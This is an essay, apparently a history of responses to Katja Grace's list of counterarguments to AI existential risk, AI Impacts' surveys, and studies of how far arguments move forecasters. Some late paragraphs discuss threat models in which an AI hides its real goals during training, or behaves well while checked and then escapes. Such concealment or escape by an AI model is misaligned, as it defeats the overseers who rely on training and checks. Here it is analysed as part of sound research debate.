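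In December the economist Robin Hanson recommended Grace's essay on Twitter. He was already an optimist about AI risk, one of four whom AI Impacts had interviewed in 2019. The essay seems to have drawn less interest from people with no stake in the argument. On Tildes, a general discussion site, a link to *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* got five votes and one comment, a quotation from Grace's introduction.

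The newsletter *Future Matters* summarised Grace's list in a few sentences, pointed readers to Jenner and Treutlein's reply, and published a long interview with her. When van der Merwe and Stafforini asked her what to make of so much disagreement about the basic argument, she said she tentatively thought it undermined the case. She also thought it probably reflected poorly on the community compared with an ideal one, though she wasn't sure any other community would have done much better.

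Grace was confused that nobody had carefully written out the case for AI existential risk much earlier, given how much people in the field love explicit reasoning. She made an exception for the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had set it out in far more detail than she had.

### "Already been addressed elsewhere"

Jenner and Treutlein published their reply on October 19, five days after Grace's post reached LessWrong. The reply has 77 points, about a fifth as many as Grace's post, so many people who read the objections probably never read the answers.

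The two researchers were glad that Grace had written the post, but they thought most of the gaps she listed had "already been addressed elsewhere" or would disappear if the argument were changed slightly. They said they were only collecting existing ideas in one place. Habryka made a similar complaint about missing considerations.

Grace practically invited this response by admitting that others might already have filled some of the gaps. Telling her that a gap has been filled is useful only with a reference that answers the point she raised. The table below covers six of the gaps.

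| Gap | Earlier work that a respondent named | Does it answer Grace? |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong values may be harmless | The report on eliciting latent knowledge | Partly. It describes a small-looking error that would be disastrous, but not how likely the error is |
| Buyers will avoid machines that cause trouble | "What failure looks like" and "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" | Partly. They explain how people could miss the trouble until too late |
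| People with AI tools may keep up with AI agents | An essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern | Partly. It gives reasons for agents to have an edge, but not the size of the edge |
| The same argument would condemn corporations | Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* | No. The commenter cited it for having made the comparison |
| Nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires | None | No |
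| Most goals end too soon to justify a takeover | None | Jenner and Treutlein argued the point themselves |

The earlier writings are strongest where Grace doubted that a failure was possible at all, as with the sensor example from the report on latent knowledge. But many of her objections are about degree, such as how strong a pressure is or how large an error will be. Respondents mostly answered those by citing explanations of how things could go wrong, which she had not asked for.

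Carlsmith's 2021 report comes closest to what Grace wanted. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The probabilities are his own judgments, so they don't measure the pressures she wanted measured, but readers can see which premise is most doubtful and argue with that one. Oddly, the clearest pointer to this work came from Grace herself, in an interview.

The comparison with corporations shows how the dismissal can be right but unhelpful. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had never heard the comparison before and thought it was terrific. Someone replied that they vaguely remembered Yudkowsky making it in a blog post, but couldn't quickly find the post. Yudkowsky had written a page called "Corporations vs. superintelligences" years earlier for Arbital, an online encyclopedia project, but someone new to the subject would have had little chance of finding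 it. The page gives essentially the same answer as Jenner and Treutlein, that corporations lack most of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

Two experienced safety researchers also published new work on some of the gaps. Turner had given up on his post about humans with different values because he couldn't get the point across. He had held it back for three months and published it after commenting on Grace's list. Steven Byrnes told Grace that he was writing about whether well-behaved AI systems could protect the world from a ruthless one, and his essay appeared on October 25. Both men had started before they read the list, so it at most led them to publish sooner, but they evidently thought that these questions still needed writing about.

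Jenner and Treutlein concluded more modestly than the phrase about earlier work suggests, listing points on which they wished for crisper arguments for and against. One was whether developers' habit of fixing problems as they appear will keep working for long enough.

### The reply that Soares did not write

The people most convinced of AI existential risk said the least about the catalogue. Fernandez asked Bensinger, Soares and Yudkowsky on Twitter for their opinions. Soares answered with a clause or so for each part of the argument, and Bensinger copied the answer into the comments on LessWrong. Soares cheered Grace both for stating her view and for stating one that was "potentially locally unpopular". He added that he might have given it more than a tweet if he were less harried, but that he probably wouldn't. When Bensinger asked what his remark about faces meant, Soares clarified it.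 Bensinger's comment includes no answer from Yudkowsky.

GreaterWrong lists five other posts by Soares from that October. One, a 26-minute essay published four days after Grace's, concerned the hope that an AI would have its own strategic reasons to leave something for humans. So he was busy that month writing at length about AI risk and answering people more optimistic than he was, although he may have drafted some of the posts earlier.

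MIRI had also put off a full written answer to the 2018 arguments for gradual progress, though Yudkowsky later debated those arguments live with Christiano. MIRI seems to have been much more likely to answer a person who asked follow-up questions than a document.

A full answer to Grace's list would have taken a lot of work, because she could raise a gap in a paragraph while a proper reply might need an essay, and there were sixteen gaps. Someone who considers the overall conclusion obvious may reasonably decide to spend the time elsewhere. One commenter suggested a quicker response, which was to list the obstacles to each of her reassuring scenarios. Such a list would at least have let readers compare the two sides' reasons, and the commenter thought it might push a reader towards expecting catastrophe.

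Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is the nearest thing to a full response, although they wrote it for the general public and not as a reply to Grace. Its opening chapters cover the same topics as the basic case. "Learning to Want" explains why training would produce systems that pursue goals, and "We'd Lose" explains why humans could not stop them. The chapter between them most relevant to Grace is "You Don't Get What You Train For", a title almost opposite to her phrase about a world in which "we basically get what we trained for".

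The chapter's argument relies on evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, and they ended up liking ice cream and artificial sweeteners. If AI training works in the same way, a system's goals could end up very far from the ones its developers rewarded, and Grace's guess that the gap would be small is wrong. She could reasonably object that evolution gave humans no examples of the values they were meant to adopt, whereas developers can train an AI on enormous amounts of human writing and judgment. Neither the book nor its online supplement, which answers common objections at greater length, provides the kind of measurement she had asked for. The reply would probably be that nobody needs one when the expected gap is so wide.

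### Ten arguments in place of one

In 2024, AI Impacts published the kind of page Grace had said she was working towards, a collection of ten arguments that she wrote with Nathan Young. It fixes some weaknesses of the earlier list. In 2022 she had assembled the basic case mostly from conversations, so readers could say it wasn't the argument they believed. The 2024 page lists people who have discussed each argument favorably, so a critic can check whether anyone holds it.

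The basic case is now only one of the ten arguments on the 2024 page, so the old objections are less sweeping. Someone who accepts everything Grace said about goals still has to deal with the arguments about dangerous tools and destructive competition. The page is therefore useful to people on both sides, but it gives them less to dispute. Readers worried about AI risk had an immediate reason to answer the 2022 piece because it had "counterarguments" in its title, while the 2024 page includes counterarguments without advocating them.

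Grace and Young also stopped relying on forum comments to find out what readers thought. They informally surveyed 500 people, including some who would never have opened a 34-minute post on LessWrong. The survey is a weak test of whether the arguments are sound, since the respondents were not experts.

The tenth argument on the page is that experts take the danger seriously. Some of the evidence comes from AI Impacts' own surveys of AI researchers, which have had a far larger audience than any of the group's other work.

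### The numbers that people quoted

AI Impacts published the results of its second survey in August 2022, about ten weeks before Grace's list reached the forums. Grace led both projects, so comparing them avoids many of the usual differences in reputation and timing.

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the survey to open an essay in *The New York Times*. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half its engineers had warned of a 10 percent chance that it would crash. They reported that over 700 researchers had answered a survey on AI risk, and that half of them put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. They did not mention that fewer than 200 people had answered the question behind that figure, or that a more general question about extinction in the same survey had a median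 answer of 5 percent.

Academics have also cited the surveys more than the list. The first survey became a journal article in 2018, and hundreds of later papers cite it. Grace released the list only as a web essay, without a literature review, so a philosopher or machine-learning researcher who wants to cite a version of the argument has good reason to choose Carlsmith's report instead.

Bias is one possible explanation for the difference, since the surveys gave alarming numbers while the list raised doubts. Two people close to the dispute did describe some social pressure. Soares called Grace's view potentially unpopular, and Grace told van der Merwe and Stafforini that social pressure to hold certain beliefs about AI risk made her trust her own judgment of it less.

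LessWrong's votes only partly support this explanation. In GreaterWrong's April 2025 figures, Grace's essay in favour of slowing down AI had 551 points, about 50% more than her list of counterarguments. Both are long essays from the same autumn and winter, so format can't explain much of the gap. However, Grace proposed a course of action in the first and argued for less certainty in the second. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" was the year's top post with 929 points, but Christiano's reply, much of which sets out where he disagrees, was close behind with 898. Members were evidently happy to reward criticism of the most pessimistic view when a well-known researcher wrote it.

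Bias inside the safety community would also have given people outside it a reason to spread the list. People who think AI risk is nonsense could have cited sixteen objections from a researcher whose office is at MIRI, but the list is awkward for that purpose too, because Grace thinks the danger is real enough to work on, many of her objections end with an admission that she doesn't know, and no single sentence sums up what she found. A survey result, by contrast, fits in a headline, and readers who have never heard of AI Impacts will still give some weight to the opinions of hundreds of AI researchers.

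AI Impacts' next survey allows a fairer test because it produced a reassuring number as well as alarming ones. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The median respondent also gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The two figures are equally easy to quote, and *New Scientist* chose the 5 percent for its headline in January 2024. News editors would probably make that choice whatever their views on AI, since a small chance of human extinction is a bigger story than a good chance that things turn out well.

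## Whether anyone changed their estimates

No one appears to have published estimates from both before and after reading the discontinuity study or Grace's 2022 list and said that the work changed their estimate.

Requiring a published revision is a strict standard, but people in the field do publish them. Carlsmith's 2021 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He gave no reason for the change, but Grace's list can't have caused it, because the list came out three months later.

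Two estimates are also comparable only if the person was asked the same question both times. AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers showed how much wording matters. Grace told Filan that the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50 percent chance of all occupations being automated within about 120 years, though she thought the two questions should be basically equivalent. Even asking for a year instead of a probability usually changed the answer by about a decade. Someone who says 10 percent in one interview and 15 percent in the next may therefore not have changed their estimate if the question was worded differently.

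Changes in behaviour would be another sign of influence, since Grace thought better answers to the big questions should affect which projects people choose. But people can change their estimates a lot without changing what they do. For example, a safety researcher whose estimate of the risk fell from 20 percent to 10 percent would probably keep the same job.

### Figures without a change

The LessWrong commenter porby put the risk at about 45 percent and said that Grace's post captured much of why the figure wasn't higher. Objections like hers had therefore lowered at least one person's estimate, but porby already held them before reading the post.

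Wei Dai, who had suggested listing the obstacles to each of Grace's reassuring scenarios, gave a figure of 80 percent. Dai's suggestion implies that a list of counterarguments can also raise a reader's estimate, if the reader finds them weaker than expected. Neither commenter said what their earlier figure was.

The most complete record, with estimates from before and after, concerns a different piece of AI Impacts' work, its examination of past world output. Christiano accepted that it contradicted his claim about historical precedent, but he kept his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent.

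### Changes without a figure

Grace's list affected what Turner published more than what he believed. After commenting on it, he released the post he had been holding back, but his comments show that he already agreed with several of her objections. He found it plausible, but far from certain, that an AI's goals would by default extend across the whole universe. He also thought that many arguments about AI goals prove too much, especially those that assume training will produce whatever it rewards. He pointed out that wolves haven't evolved biological sniper rifles, even though evolution would have rewarded them for it.

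The list's reviewer in LessWrong's annual review said the section on goal-directedness had helped with thinking about threat models, or specific accounts of how AI could cause harm. Habryka, who disagreed with most of the arguments, reported a similar benefit. This kind of change can lead researchers to choose different work even if their overall estimate of the risk stays the same. For example, a researcher might still put the risk at 20 percent but decide that more of it comes from competition between companies than from a single system with a fixed goal.

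The discontinuity study did surprise one LessWrong user, but only on rereading, when it turned out to contain more jumps than the user remembered.

Filan made a smaller change during his interview with Grace. He had argued that the loop in which AI improves AI might be tighter, and therefore faster, than other feedback loops in the economy. Grace said she would want to see a quantitative model before believing that this loop would be exceptional, and Filan then admitted that his argument seemed weaker now that he had said it aloud. Most changes of mind probably also happen in conversation and without numbers attached, so there is no record of them unless someone recorded the conversation.

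Filan also remarked that many people seemed to still expect fast progress after AI Impacts published its 2018 page, and that nobody seemed to have written a response. Grace didn't know of one either. She guessed that at least some readers had changed their minds "somewhat", but probably not much overall. This is one person's impression from 2021, before her list existed. But Grace was better placed than most to hear about private changes of mind, and she had reason to hope the work had mattered, so her low estimate is believable.

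Grace named one clear effect of AI Impacts' research on her own views, from the 2016 survey. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Grace found it "pretty wild" that mainstream machine-learning researchers would say this about their own field. She told Filan that because of this result, she saw more support for trying to steer AI towards good outcomes than she had before.

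### Grace's own estimate

By 2021 Grace had many of the objections she would publish the following year. She told Filan that AI might not have much room to improve on people at the most important tasks, that the goals AI learned in training might be close to human ones, and that the most competent actor doesn't always win. She did not expect every objection to hold up. She thought someone could plausibly refute the first, and she considered it a real problem that a system might only appear to have the intended goals.

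Grace also counted a broad range of outcomes as disasters. AI systems might obey the law, trade with people and leave them slightly richer, but then use the rest of the universe for things that no human values. This didn't seem very much like human extinction to Filan, but Grace thought it would mean losing basically all the value the future could have had. So two people could agree about what is going to happen and still give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

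In her 2022 list, she concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", though she didn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In an interview soon after AI Impacts published its August 2022 survey, she put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7 percent. Her main reason for optimism was that the AI safety community might be wrong, and that AI would fail to destroy the world for the same mundane reasons other things do.

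Grace gave a much higher figure in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She said that the last time she had partly calculated and partly guessed her estimate, she "came up with like 19%", and that it might have risen since.

She may not have raised her estimate from 7 percent to 19. So large a rise would be odd for someone who had just published a long list of reasons for doubt, and she didn't say when she made the calculation that gave 19 percent, so it could be older than the 7 percent. The two figures also came from different methods. Given what AI Impacts had found about wording, a gap of this size between a quick answer and a rough calculation isn't very surprising.

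She thought she might have raised her estimate even further, for reasons that had little to do with the list. She usually asked whether people could make AI go well if they had human values and tried. People's behaviour on Twitter had made her wonder how many would actively try to destroy things for entertainment, though she allowed that this "might just be visceral fear". The COVID-19 pandemic had also surprised her. If someone had described it to her in advance, she would have expected people to be wearing excellent masks by the second day, but some took years to move on from basic ones. She suspected that her estimates didn't account enough for such behaviour.

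Her views on the arguments themselves shifted in both directions. She was most hopeful about AI goals, and she had a new doubt about the theory that a system would hide its real goals during training. In the usual account, the system behaves well so that its developers don't destroy it. Training adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, after good behaviour as well as bad, so the version that decided to behave well doesn't survive intact either way. To protect its goals, the system would have to know which adjustments would preserve them, which would require understanding how its own mind works. And if its real goals don't affect what it does, it isn't clear what training will do to them.

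She added that the language models of 2023 reasoned better when users prompted them to reason in writing, which suggested that they could not easily sustain a separate, hidden line of reasoning. This is reassuring only for models that need to write out their reasoning. She also said she didn't know the details of the theory well enough to judge it properly.

Elsewhere in the 2023 conversation, Grace discussed points against her own list of counterarguments. She had been puzzled by the objection that the most facelike image possible might not look like a face, since nobody would choose to use that image. One of the hosts suggested that a system might give sensible results while people could check them, then become powerful enough to escape and start maximizing. Grace said she could see how that would be concerning. In answer to her own argument about corporations, she suggested that they may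 really be taking over the world, only very slowly, and that AI would speed them up. She told Hear This Idea that none of her counterarguments was a knockdown one, and that they were mostly reasons why things might be less bad.

In 2024, after two years of replies, she evidently still held several of them. That year's page by Grace and Young gives three short counterarguments to the basic case, all from her earlier list: AI goals may not be bad for humans, power takes many forms besides competence, and the same reasoning seems to count equally against corporations.

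The page also lists Grace as having favorably discussed a different argument for AI risk. According to this argument, if AI gave people far more power, those who broadly agree today about what is good might choose futures that most others would consider catastrophic. Someone with that worry could reject the whole basic case and still put the risk well above zero.

### The move toward expecting continuous progress

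More visibly, a growing number of safety researchers expected AI to improve without a sudden jump. The evidence is mostly what people said about one another. By spring 2019, a LessWrong user was calling the two 2018 essays takedowns and asking for rebuttals, and in 2020 Garfinkel raised similar doubts on a podcast with a large audience. But Filan's impression in 2021 was that many people still expected fast progress.

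Some apparent changes of mind may also have been changes of subject. Filan was tired of hearing that everybody had totally changed their mind about how AI poses a risk. He saw the older worry about slightly wrong goals and the newer one about deceptive systems as parts of one problem, the difficulty of writing a program that ends up with the motivations its programmers want. Similarly, in the debate about sudden progress, Soares rejected the word "discontinuity" while predicting what Grace would have called one, so a researcher who stops using the word may still expect the event.

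AI Impacts' 2018 page and Christiano's essay appeared a day apart, so their effects are nearly impossible to separate by date, and what people said about them is more helpful. Garfinkel singled out Christiano's essay, which also gave readers a positive reason to expect gradual change. AI Impacts' page was mainly about why the arguments for a jump were weak, so a reader could accept every reply on it and be left with only a base rate.

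From 2020, researchers had evidence from AI itself. In January of that year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent. GPT-3, released that May, roughly continued the pattern. A steady decline in error doesn't guarantee steady progress in what a model can do, but a forecaster with a curve like this needs data about other technologies, such as ships, much less.

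The main update of the discontinuity study came out in between, in April 2020. Grace had found jumps to be more common than she had thought, so a careful reader should have become slightly more open to one. The study is therefore a poor explanation for any move towards continuity after that date, unless readers took away a stronger message than it contained, as some did. The 2018 page, with its "extremely low base rate", is a better explanation.

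Christiano's essay probably did the most to start the shift, and the scaling results did the most to sustain it. AI Impacts most likely made the position easier to defend by answering the opposing arguments in one place and supplying a historical record to cite. This influence is hard to detect in anyone's estimates.

### How far argument moves forecasters

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that researches how to make better predictions, suggest that people seldom change their estimates of AI risk by much, even after hearing good arguments. If so, the lack of recorded updates counts less against AI Impacts' work than it otherwise would.

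The institute held a persuasion tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions. They made forecasts alone, then debated in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters' (3 percent compared with 0.38 percent).

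In 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive study. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical looked for the sources of their disagreement about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Measured in odds, both groups moved by similar and modest amounts. The concerned group went from 1:3 to 1:4, a fall of a quarter, and the sceptics went from 1:999 to about 1:832, a rise of a fifth. The gap between them shrank from 333-fold to roughly 208-fold. In percentage points, the concerned group moved much further, by 5 points against 0.02, but odds give a fairer comparison because percentage points understate differences between small probabilities.

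Grace's list came out partway through the tournament, and participants in either study could have read it. But neither study gave an AI Impacts page to some people and withheld it from others, so even a large shift would not have shown the effect of AI Impacts' work. The results do give a sense of scale. If eight weeks of organised discussion lowers a group's odds by a quarter, a single essay might lower a reader's odds by a few percent, a change few people would notice, let alone announce.

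*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes a casual before-and-after survey of the American public that AI Impacts later ran while preparing its page of ten arguments. Grace and Young were curious whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to compel other people.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four polls of around 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated it from 1 to 5 and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control for comparison.

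The control is important because people may change their answer simply from being asked twice. If estimates rose by four points after a real argument and by three after the control, only one point would be due to the argument's content. The answer format could also affect the results. Participants used a text box, a slider or buttons that showed ranges, and someone who moved from 2 to 8 percent would show no change if one button covered both.

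The survey was too small to detect modest effects. If its 500 respondents were divided evenly, there were about 45 for each argument. A standard deviation of 15 percentage points in how much individual answers changed is plausible for a question most people have never considered. The standard error would then be about 2.2 points for the average change for one argument, and about 3.2 points for the difference between an argument and the control. An argument would have to beat the control by more than six points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

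Grace and Young ended up running four polls because they found the results "very confusing", and they warned that they had not analysed the data carefully or checked it for errors. Their design is still the closest AI Impacts has come to measuring persuasion, but it tested arguments for AI risk, so it couldn't have shown whether Grace's sixteen objections lower anyone's estimate.

Readers on LessWrong, a more informed audience, also saw the ten arguments, along with a poll that asked whether they found each one compelling. The poll didn't measure how much each argument raised their estimates of the risk, since a reader can find an argument compelling and think it adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Adding up the answers wouldn't show the total effect either, because, as Grace and Young note, the arguments often overlap and don't rely on independent evidence.

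One commenter on Grace and Young's LessWrong post wanted the poll to ask how much each argument alone would change a reader's probability of catastrophe, with options from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. Such a poll would have come close to showing whether readers changed their estimates, which the record on both of AI Impacts' works doesn't show. A second commenter replied that the scale would at least have to use odds, because the same argument moves people by different numbers of percentage points depending on where they start. An argument that doubles the odds takes someone from 50 percent to 67 percent, but takes someone at 99 percent only to 99.5 percent. The second commenter guessed that assigning odds to arguments like these would still be too hard.
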